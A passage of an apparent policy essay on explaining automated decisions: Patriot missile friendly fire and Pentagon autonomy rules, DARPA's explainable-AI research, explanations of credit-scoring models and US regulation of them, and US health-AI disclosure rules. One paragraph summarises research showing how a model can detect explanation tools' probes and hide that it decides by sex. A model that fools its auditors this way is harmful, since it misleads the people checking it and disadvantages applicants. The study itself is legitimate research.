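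Central Command's investigation differed a little from Hawley's account. It found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet itself for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In Hawley's account, the officer needed to know what his own order would make the system do at least as much as he needed to know why it had reported a missile.

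### Why crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles there, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Suppose Patriot mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat. It would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

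Earlier tests had revealed classification errors of this kind. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that software upgrades hadn't fully fixed them and that operators' training didn't cover them. Developers assumed that operators would catch the mistakes but never tested whether they could.

After the shootings, the US military moved towards more human control while the war was still going on. An army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually rather than automatically, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. The army later came closest to seeking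 explanations from Patriot when it taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's main policy on automated weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected. Both must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

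| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The same words |
| Operator's controls and displays | "readily understandable to trained operators" | The same words, with an example: showing which actions fall to the operator and which to the system |
| Feedback on the system's status | "traceable" | "transparent" |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
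| Technology and data | No clause on explaining them | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" |

The directive's phrase about human judgment doesn't create a duty to explain each target. For example, a ship's captain might switch on an automatic defence for an hour in a sector where she expects missiles and has ruled out civilian traffic. She has exercised judgment about the use of force even if the system never gives a reason for any shot. A weapon that explained every target in full but fired before anyone could read the explanation might fail the standard. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so the amount of judgment required can vary with the weapon and the situation.

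Hawley is sceptical of standards like this. Air defence had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control". In his experience, nobody clearly defined the requirement, and it had little effect on how the army built or used its systems. An officer could claim to meet it by having someone sit at the console.

The directive is more specific about testing. Both versions require "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" trials that account for enemies who adapt. The 2012 version also required new tests after any later change, to make sure it hadn't degraded critical safety features.

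Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before use. Systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which defend ships or bases under human supervision against attacks too sudden or numerous to handle otherwise, are exempt from this review but must still meet the rules on human judgment, displays and testing. In 2012 the Pentagon also allowed its deputy secretary to waive the conditions for senior approval, apart from the legal review, in cases of "urgent military operational need". The exemption and the waiver are the clearest signs in the directive that military pressure could relax a safeguard, but they relax a review by officials and don't remove a right to an explanation.

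The clause on explainable technology was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, connects it with the rise of deep learning, whose models are much harder to inspect than Patriot's written rules. The clause calls for staff to be able to explain the technology and its data sources, but not for the weapon to explain why it chose a particular target. It also calls for "appropriate" technologies, in proportion to the harm an unintended attack could do, which gives developers much latitude.

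Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision made the approval process clearer without adding major limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The Pentagon said that the core of the policy hadn't changed, and gave three reasons for the update: new technology, reorganisation within the department and a changed security environment (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The last may refer to rivals such as China. But the Pentagon also added a new rule on understanding weapons, which it would have been unlikely to do if fear of rivals had been weakening such rules. It seems more likely to have softened the wording on testing because no test can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave.

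By 2023, the Pentagon had kept and slightly extended its requirement that operators understand their weapons, but it had never required an explanation for each target.

### What "traceable" required

The new clause followed from five principles for military AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For AI to be traceable, relevant staff must have an "appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The principle also calls for auditable methods and data sources, and a documented design.

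Full traceability means being able to reconstruct both how a system was built and how it produced a result. The Pentagon's wording is much stronger on the first. Suppose a program labels a vehicle as a missile launcher, and after the vehicle is bombed it turns out to have been a civilian fuel tanker. Good records would show which images the developers trained the program on, who labelled them and how often it made mistakes in tests. An investigator might discover from them that the training images included no such tankers. But the records wouldn't show what in this particular image had produced the label, unless the designers had made the program store that too.

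The Pentagon applied the principles mainly through paperwork and contracts. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, published guidelines under which contractors answered questions such as where their data came from and how they would audit the finished system. Precise standards came more slowly. The 2023 directive, issued three years after the Pentagon adopted the principles, still assigned officials to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting them into effect.

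### DARPA's research on explanations

The Pentagon had meanwhile been paying for research on explanations of individual results. DARPA, its agency for high-risk research, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to produce machine-learning systems that users could understand and trust to the right degree, without losing much accuracy. Eleven teams built such systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

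The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In one, software makes recommendations from a large body of data, and an analyst has to decide which to act on. In the other, an operator directs an autonomous vehicle or robot and needs to know how it will behave on its next mission. The studies compared people who received explanations with people who used similar systems without them. Researchers measured how well users performed the task and whether they liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do and trusted it when they should.

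In their retrospective on the programme, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report that about 12,700 people took part. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but didn't always perform better with them. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and different users needed different kinds.

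Most participants worked unsupervised, often online, and weren't soldiers under attack, so the results are weak evidence about combat. They do fit the earlier accidents, though. The Patriot crews most needed help when the system was wrong. Rogers already had more information than he could absorb, and a paragraph of reasons might have distracted him from the number that mattered, the aircraft's altitude.

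DARPA's motive also suggests that military competition can favor explanations. Like MYCIN's developers, DARPA expected people to reject advice they couldn't understand, and an army gains nothing from a fast system that its soldiers refuse to use. Patriot came close to being such a system in 2003, when the Air Force began requiring permission for every shot. No more missiles came after that, but crews often couldn't have obtained permission in time to stop a ballistic missile, and Hawley considers that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war.

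### Speed, law and testing

The military case for acting without an explanation is strongest when an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. Even Hawley, who warned the army against relying on automatic mode, accepts that people can't directly control every step of intercepting a ballistic missile. The case is weaker when commanders are choosing which building to bomb, because they can often spend a few more minutes without risking immediate death, though they may want to decide faster than their enemy.

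The law of war is another reason to take those minutes. People who plan or order an attack must do what is feasible to verify that the target is military, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both versions of the directive leave this responsibility with the people who authorise and operate the weapon. A commander therefore needs better grounds for believing that a target is lawful than the word "hostile" on a screen alone.

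But the law doesn't require the grounds to be true. Crowe judged Rogers by what Rogers believed at the time, including a false identification and a false altitude. A US lender's reasons for refusing a loan, by contrast, must accurately describe what it considered. Because a commander could make an honest and reasonable mistake and still meet the legal standard, armies have less legal incentive than one might expect to find out exactly how their software reached its conclusion.

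One alternative is to rely on testing. A commander who can't examine how a weapon reaches its decisions might still trust it because it has performed well in thousands of realistic trials, much as Ghassemi and colleagues recommend for medical AI. Testing works reasonably well when the targets have a distinctive speed and path, as ballistic missiles do. It is harder to rely on when software picks out buildings or people from surveillance data, as the Pentagon's Maven system has since helped to do in wartime, because the enemy can change its behaviour after the tests. Testing also doesn't help much if nobody acts on the results. In a 2006 trial of new Patriot software, Hawley's team found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. The request to release the software mostly did not address the problems with operators and training.

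Whether an explanation could have saved the Tornado depends partly on how long the Patriot crew had to decide, which is disputed. The British board found that they had about a minute, and that if they had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. If their screen had shown that the warning was based on little more than a steep descent and a missing reply, they might have used part of that minute to radio the neighbouring battery. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds, in which case they could have done little except trust the symbol or hold their fire.

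## Credit decisions by machine learning, 2008 to 2026

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Scorecards made this easy because a lender could use subtraction to find where an applicant had lost points. Machine learning made the reasons harder to find and gave lenders a motive to resist the requirement, because a model that was harder to explain might predict better.

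In June 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sued the card company CompuCredit. It alleged that the company had limited customers' credit partly because of where they shopped, including pawn shops and night clubs. Customers would probably not guess that a night club bill, unlike a missed payment, could count against them. The CFPB (2024) later cited the case in guidance on how specific a lender's reasons must be.

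### More accurate models and more data

Unlike a scorecard, most machine-learning models can learn from combinations of factors. A common type builds hundreds of decision trees, each sorting borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions. Such a model may give high balances little weight for someone with a twenty-year credit history but a great deal for someone who opened three accounts last month.

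In *Consumer Credit-Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2010), Khandani, Kim and Lo used decision trees to forecast credit risk among customers of a large US bank. Their data ran from January 2005 to April 2009 and combined credit bureau records with the bank's transaction records. They estimated that cutting credit lines based on the forecasts would save 6% to 25% of total losses. This estimate does not measure how much the forecasts improved on a good scorecard.

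Some of the improvement comes from new data, regardless of the algorithm. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Berg, Burg and colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online retailer that let customers pay after delivery. Details such as the type of phone a customer used, the time of day and whether she typed her name in lower case predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau score, with an AUC of 0.696 against 0.683. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.736.

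The researchers used an ordinary statistical model, so the reasons for its results would have been easy to find. Disclosing them, however, would create a problem that lenders did not have when they used years in a job as a factor. A customer who learned that typing in lower case had counted against her could use capitals next time without becoming any more likely to pay, and the factor would soon stop predicting who would pay.

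The online lender Upstart used machine learning with new kinds of data, including applicants' education. In 2017 the CFPB promised not to take action against Upstart's model under fair-lending law, on condition that the company reported its results. By 2019 Upstart reported that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. In 2022 it asked the agency to end the arrangement so that it could change its model without waiting for a review. Regulatory delay was evidently a burden to Upstart, but the delay came from a voluntary fair-lending arrangement and was unrelated to giving applicants reasons for decisions.

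Competition makes accuracy more valuable than it appears from these figures. Suppose 100 borrowers look identical on an old scorecard and 10 of them will default. A rival with a better model separates them into 50 with a 4% risk and 50 with a 16% risk, and offers the safer half a lower rate. Once the safer borrowers leave, the first lender is still charging for a 10% risk, but 16% of its remaining customers will default. A lender in this position has good reason to want a better model quickly, and to resent a rule that stops it from using one.

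It is much less clear how often the duty to give reasons stops lenders from using better models. In 2018 the scoring company Fair Isaac held a contest in which teams had to train a black box on home equity loan data and then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a model that needed no separate explanation and was about as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried. Equifax, one of the big US credit bureaus, developed a neural network in which a worsening factor can only raise the predicted risk, and marketed it as able to meet the duty to give reasons by producing reason codes.

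### How to divide a prediction

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for an applicant with neither of two warning signs. Factor A, card balances close to the limit, raises the prediction to 20%. Factor B, several new accounts, raises it to 15%. An applicant with both gets 45%, because the model has learned that the two together are much riskier than either alone.

Separately, one factor adds 10 points and the other adds 5. Together they add 35, so 20 points come from the combination, and a lender that has to rank its reasons must divide those 20 points between the two factors. The most popular method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to share a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives the amount she adds when she joins the team, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Lundberg and Lee adapted the idea to machine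 learning in 2017 with a tool called SHAP.

| Order of adding the factors | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| B, then A | 45 − 15 = 30 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

The averages add up to the full 35 points. The lender can therefore list high balances as its main reason and new accounts as its second.

These numbers don't measure how far the applicant's predicted risk would fall if she changed one thing. If she pays down her cards, it falls from 45% to 15%, which is 30 points rather than 20. If she waits until her new accounts are no longer new, it falls to 20%, which is 25 points rather than 15. Whether either change gets her a loan depends on the lender's cutoff, which the method doesn't use. If the lender refuses anyone above 18%, only paying down the cards would be enough. At a cutoff of 25% either change would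 be enough, and at 12% she would need both. She would receive the same two reasons in the same order at all three cutoffs.

The numbers also depend on whom the lender compares her with. The calculation above uses someone with neither warning sign. If the lender instead uses a typical approved applicant who already has several new accounts, the comparison starts at 15%, high balances account for all 30 points of the difference, and new accounts are no longer listed as a reason. A scorecard's reasons can also change with the comparison, but a scorecard has no combined effects to divide among the factors.

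Real models have many more factors. Ten factors can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software often relies on samples or shortcuts. The calculation also requires a definition of what it means for a factor to be absent. For example, a model might use only income, in a data set where job title reveals income exactly. One version of the Shapley method measures how much each factor helps to predict the model's output. Either income or job title is enough to predict it, so if low income raised the risk by 20 points, each is assigned 10. The lender could then give the applicant's job as a reason, although the model never used it. Another version changes the model's inputs directly and correctly assigns zero to job title, but it may test applicants who don't exist, such as a surgeon on a cleaner's wage.

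### Tools that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on several data sets, including one of German loan applicants. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, and sometimes on whether a feature had raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such conflicts at work. The data scientists had no agreed way to resolve them, and some used the method they knew best.

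FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test tools that explain the decisions of credit models. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), covers tools from seven companies and open-source tools. The researchers trained models of varying complexity on credit bureau data and had the tools identify why each model had refused particular applicants. They judged the answers on fidelity (whether the features a tool named really drove the prediction), consistency (whether different tools named the same features) and usability (whether the information helped a lender comply or an applicant improve their chances of approval).

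Some tools identified features that mattered, even in the complex models. No tool was best on every test, and results depended heavily on the users' choices. A short list of reasons was also a poor guide to getting approved, because an applicant who changed only the listed factors might still be rejected.

These results are more encouraging for lenders than the general research on disagreement. Two tools can select different features and both be right, particularly when the features overlap, as "balances too high" and "too little unused credit" do. An applicant would respond to either reason in much the same way. Disagreement is more serious if one tool attributes the decision to her balances and another to her job.

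### Whether a notice can comply and still mislead

A letter that cites a job title the model never used breaks the rule that reasons must be accurate. But the CFPB's commentary requires so little detail that a lender can lawfully give the applicant with both warning signs two true reasons, "balances too high" and "too many new accounts," without telling her that most of her extra risk came from the combination. She would still have a poor idea of how the model works.

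False reasons can be hard to detect. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how to deceive two popular tools that explain a model's decisions by feeding it altered cases and measuring how its output changes. The researchers added a component that detected the altered cases and applied a harmless rule to them. Using the German loan data, they built a model that decided real cases by sex while the tools attributed its decisions to something else.

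A lender that did this on purpose would be committing fraud. The more common danger seems to be an honest lender that buys an explanation tool and never checks it. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that some models used more than 1,000 variables, and that its examiners had found lenders that hadn't properly validated their methods for choosing which reasons to give applicants. The examiners told the lenders to test those methods. Applicants could not have found the fault themselves, as was also true of the refusal letters of the 1970s.

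### The CFPB moves from flexibility to strictness

The CFPB's July 2020 blog post *Innovation spotlight* encouraged lenders to experiment. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB publishes blog post on providing adverse action notices* (2020) quotes its concern that uncertainty about the rules "may be slowing" the adoption of AI, especially in lending. Patrice Alexander Ficklin, who ran the agency's fair lending office, wrote that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility", according to Mondaq's *CFPB says creditors must provide reasons for taking adverse action*.

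The agency did not offer to exempt lenders from giving reasons. Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) shows that it was still unsure how accurate explanation methods were, particularly for deep learning. It also asked how lenders could describe unfamiliar data in words consumers would understand, and said that what it learned might support an amendment to the regulation.

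Under a new director, Rohit Chopra, the CFPB took a much firmer position in May 2022. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they had to give specific and accurate reasons even if their models were complex. In a footnote, it said lenders could use post hoc explanations but had to be able to validate their accuracy, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. The agency also added a disclaimer to its 2020 blog post, calling the post incomplete and stating that lenders may not use technology whose decisions they can't accurately explain.

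In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB said that a lender may not pick the closest reason from the checklist on Regulation B's sample form if it isn't the true one. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably won't do, even if the lender believes that her profession predicts low income. If a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to mention the type of shop, its location or what she bought.

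Lawyers writing for the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor saw "overt suspicion" of AI in the 2023 circular. Their better point was that the sample form itself uses phrases as broad as "unable to verify income". The circular seemed to require more detail from a lender that used shopping data than from one that used an ordinary credit report. That difference is arguably justified, because people already know roughly what a late payment is and why it matters. But it puts an extra burden on lenders that try new data, so competitors that stick with credit reports can comply more easily even if the new data predict better.

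### The circulars go and the duty stays

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB, now under an acting director appointed by President Trump, withdrew 67 guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 among them.

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives three reasons for the withdrawals. The agency now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. It was cutting back enforcement in line with Trump's orders to deregulate, so it needed less guidance. And it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that weren't binding. The agency added that the withdrawals weren't necessarily final.

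The withdrawn circulars interpreted a duty to give reasons that Congress had created, so lenders must still give specific reasons, and Regulation B's official commentary still requires them to be accurate. The warning against ticking the closest item on the checklist also still applies, because it comes from the regulation and the circular only repeated it. Lenders lost the CFPB's worked examples and its explicit statement about validating post hoc explanations. They gained a good deal of practical freedom, because the agency said that while it reviewed the documents it would not prioritise action against firms that ignored the withdrawn guidance.

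Consumers' lawyers and states can still enforce the requirements. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advised consumers' lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its automated lending, including that its refusal notices were inaccurate. A state can bring such cases for its own residents, but most states lack anything like the CFPB's power to examine lenders routinely.

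US law still entitles people to learn the same things about a credit decision as before, but enforcement of the duty to give reasons has weakened.

### The 2026 rule on discrimination

The CFPB changed Regulation B on 22 April 2026, with effect from 21 July. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), is mainly about discrimination. It removes the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a neutral policy that harmed one group more than others, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

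The CFPB's rule amending Regulation B does not change the section on adverse action notices. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists that section among the parts that "remain untouched", and NCLC had no reason to play down the damage, since it opposes the rule and is helping to challenge it in court.

The rule could still make an explanation less useful by limiting how a customer can challenge a decision, even if she receives the same information as before. Suppose a card company's model lowers the credit limits of people who shop at certain discount stores, most of whom belong to one ethnic group, and a customer from that group receives a notice naming the stores. Under the old regulation, she could have argued that the policy hurt her group and that the company could have managed its risk another way. She now has to show that the company chose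 the factor in order to disadvantage her group.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared machine learning with older methods on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. A model can produce this disparity without anyone intending it. Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some states' laws. A court could also reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

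Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists SolasAI as one of the plaintiffs. SolasAI sells software for detecting bias in models and took part in the FinRegLab tests, so it has a commercial interest as well as relevant expertise. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts community development group filed the other lawsuit on 29 October.

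A less prominent rule of 1 May 2026 dealt more directly with reasons for refusal. An earlier regulation would have required lenders to report data on their small-business loans to the CFPB, including why they refused applicants. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* says the agency removed the reasons from the required data because collecting them would raise the cost of credit and might make it scarcer. Business applicants keep their right to reasons, but regulators lose a way to notice, for example, that one lender gives the same vague reason for nine refusals in ten.

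### Competition or politics?

The clearest argument based on innovation appears in the 2020 blog post, which raised the concern that legal uncertainty was holding back AI. In 2026 the CFPB similarly suggested that lenders might avoid innovative or cheaper policies for fear of their effects on protected groups. Neither argument is quite about competitive pressure, because a lender that hesitates over unclear law loses business only if its rivals don't hesitate, and US lenders all faced the same law.

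Opposition to fair-lending rules explains the 2026 changes much better than competitive pressure does. The CFPB relied mainly on its reading of the statute, and also cited an executive order that told agencies to eliminate, as far as possible, liability for unintended effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, and it answered the policy objections by saying that "policy cannot override the law". Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* places the rule among several moves against fair-lending supervision, including a banking regulator's decision to defer its fair-lending examinations. In January 2026 the CFPB and the Justice Department had also withdrawn a statement, unrelated to AI, on lenders' treatment of immigrants, as Steptoe describes.

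The withdrawal of the circulars looks more like general deregulation than an effort to free American lenders to compete by using better models. Had that been the aim, officials would presumably have singled out the two documents about models. Instead, they withdrew both along with guidance on overdrafts, car repossession and medical debt. The list even included an advisory opinion on wage advances from December 2020, during Trump's first term.

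Some lenders wanted relief. Industry groups supported the 2026 rule, and a credit union association looked forward to "greater flexibility". But its members had complained of unpredictable examinations, which would burden a lender even if it had no competitors. The competitive case for weakening explanations would need different evidence, such as a lender that gave up a more accurate model because it couldn't explain it, then lost customers to a rival that used such a model without explaining it. Such cases may exist unreported, since a lender has little reason to publicise one.

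### Europe's courts and its postponed law

European courts have strengthened the right to an explanation, while legislators have delayed a new right to one. A German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, claimed trade secrecy for the rest and argued that the bank had made the decision.

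The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The ruling put the duty to explain the score on the company that produced it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the scoring company, which did, could say it had made no decision.

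In its February 2025 judgment against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court suggested that such a company might explain a result by telling the customer how much it would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. It would help the applicant with high card balances more than a Shapley ranking, because she would learn that paying down the balances would cut her risk from 45% to 15%.

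SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score, which adds up points for 12 criteria to a total between 100 and 999 so that consumers can follow the calculation. The rulings may not be the only cause, because the company also had a poor reputation to repair. Even so, a dominant scoring company chose to move back towards a scorecard when more complex models were easily available.

The European right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank may not have to explain a decision if an employee genuinely weighs the score against other evidence. A US lender must give reasons whether a person or a program made the decision.

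The AI Act was supposed to add to these protections. It classes credit scoring as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud, so the July 2026 law that delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 also delayed them for credit scoring. It is less clear whether the delay affects Article 86, the Act's own right to an explanation. The Commission's original proposal for the delay didn't mention Article 86, but it would have postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the right applies only to those systems. Borrowers might therefore not be able to enforce the right before December 2027.

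The delay is weak evidence about competition in lending, because it also covers software for hiring and for marking exams, and a bank in Lyon doesn't lose many borrowers to banks outside the EU's reach. Legislators also left in place a separate 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses a consumer automatically, the directive entitles the consumer to ask for a person to step in, to receive a clear explanation of the assessment and to request a review of the decision.

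## Medical software, 2023 to 2026: new disclosure rules and a wider exemption

In April 2023 the US health department proposed requiring suppliers of electronic health records to disclose facts about predictive tools such as Epic's sepsis model. It finalised the rule, HTI-1, in January 2024. In October 2026 it issued another rule, HTI-5, repealing those requirements. Between the two rules, the FDA widened its exemption for software that advises clinicians.

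### Thirty-one facts about a tool

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which is responsible for HTI-1, certifies health record systems but doesn't license medical software. Although certification is voluntary, hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, and nearly all acute-care hospitals use certified systems. ONC could therefore affect most of the market by changing the certification requirements.

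From January 2025, suppliers whose certified systems included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, the data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Many people called the disclosure a model card or compared it to a nutrition label. Suppliers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

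Suppose a readmission tool gives a woman with heart failure a 40% chance of returning to hospital within a month. Its label might disclose that the developer trained it on 200,000 adults from eight city hospitals and never tested it on dialysis patients. If she is on dialysis, her doctor has good reason to distrust the score. But the label is the same for every patient, so it can't show whether her age, kidney results or three earlier admissions raised her score to 40%.

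HTI-1 therefore required disclosure of facts about a tool but gave nobody a right to learn why the tool had reached a particular result. It could still have helped with the main fault in Epic's model, its poor accuracy, because a hospital choosing between two sepsis tools could have compared how well each had performed and on which patients. The health department estimated that better choices of this kind could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. It relied on competition to produce this benefit, because suppliers would have to compete on accuracy once buyers could see it.

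### The case for removing the labels

The office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed HTI-5 on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the labels became compulsory. It based the proposal partly on an order by President Trump that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (ASTP/ONC, 2025). The order directed agencies to revisit actions they had taken under President Biden's order on AI safety. This was an awkward argument for removing the labels, since the office acknowledged that it had proposed them more than six months before Biden's order.

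The office also doubted that anybody used the labels. Suppliers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them, and the office had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It had found no research showing that hospitals were choosing better tools, so it concluded that the savings it had predicted weren't appearing. But the labels had been available for less than a year, and information about what hospital staff open in a private record system rarely becomes public. Suppliers could more easily count how often the labels were opened, but the proposal cites no figures from them.

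In April 2025 the suppliers' trade group, the EHR Association, also objected that rigorous requirements applied to certified systems "but not the many other tech companies working in this space", which it called "simply unacceptable". The office accepted that its powers were too limited to treat similar products alike, and added that suppliers found the duties burdensome and harmful to innovation.

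### Who wanted to keep them

A large majority of public comments opposed removing the labels, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the office had the wrong readers in mind, because the hospital committees that choose, buy and check software might study a model card even if a doctor on a night shift was unlikely to.

California's attorney general had some evidence that hospitals needed the information. In August 2022 the office began asking hospitals how they used commercial decision tools (California Department of Justice, 2026). Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased. They generally knew little about how the tools worked, and reported that vendors treated important information as proprietary.

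The attorney general's letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Like the doctors who told Teach and Shortliffe in 1981 that they wanted explanations, the respondents were describing what they valued, and the coalition's members probably care more about transparency than most people do. The adoption of the coalition's model cards by 36 health systems is better evidence of demand because using the cards took effort.

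In other comments, AAJ (2026), which represents trial lawyers, argued that the labels helped protect patients from AI errors. WEDI, a health information technology group, said physicians had told it that the decision-support requirements were valuable. The American Hospital Association welcomed many of the deregulatory steps in the proposal as a whole (AHA (2026)).

Removing the labels also shifts some of the work to hospitals. Federal law requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use a patient's race, sex, age or disability as an input. Without labels, each hospital has to ask the supplier for information that the supplier could have documented once for all its customers. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. A large university hospital may be able to insist on that, but a small rural one probably has less bargaining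 power.

The office published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditor, so the labels remain compulsory until then. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the office significantly scaled back its plans, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed to remove. The rule still abolishes the labels and the risk management duties.

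### Unequal rules and vendors' costs

The EHR Association's complaint is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure. An industry told its regulator that it bore a compliance burden its rivals avoided, and the regulator cited this as a reason for removing the burden. The companies were in the same position as a lender in the earlier game that has to keep explanations while its rival is free to drop them. The office couldn't extend the duty to the other companies, so it released the ones already covered. California called this a "lowest common denominator" approach.

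It is much less clear that suppliers lost any business because of the labels. Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH provide most US hospital record systems, and a hospital is unlikely to replace its whole system because a competitor's sepsis alert has no label. The more plausible threat is a smaller company that sells a single tool to run alongside the record system, but the proposal doesn't identify a sale that a certified supplier lost to one. California also argued that certification helps suppliers because buyers treat it as a sign that a product can be trusted.

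Competition between countries explains even less. A foreign company selling a certified record system to an American hospital would have had to publish the same facts. The order on AI dominance gave officials a political reason to act, but the proposal doesn't name any foreign competitor that the labels were helping.

Cost and a general preference for deregulation explain more of the decision. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the expected savings as $108.1 million a year, or about $1.55 billion in total when discounted at 7% a year. That figure covers the whole rule, much of which has nothing to do with AI. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also argues that lighter requirements will bring more competitors into the market. This resembles Senator Helms's worry in the 1970s that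 paperwork would favour large lenders.

The office dropped the disclosure duty mainly because of cost, deregulation and doubts about whether anyone used the labels. Unequal coverage strengthened the case, and may help explain why the office removed this duty but kept others it had planned to remove.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support on 6 January 2026, eight days after the HTI-5 proposal appeared. The agency put the new version into effect without first asking for public comment. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to encourage innovation and wanted the agency to keep pace with Silicon Valley. He told Fox Business that companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it only provides information.

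The guidance couldn't change the four criteria in the Cures Act, which only Congress can amend. It changed how the agency applies them.

| Criterion for exemption | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doesn't analyse images or signals | Software that reads scans is a device | Same |
| 2. Uses medical information | Covers information such as diagnoses and clinical guidelines | Same basic test |
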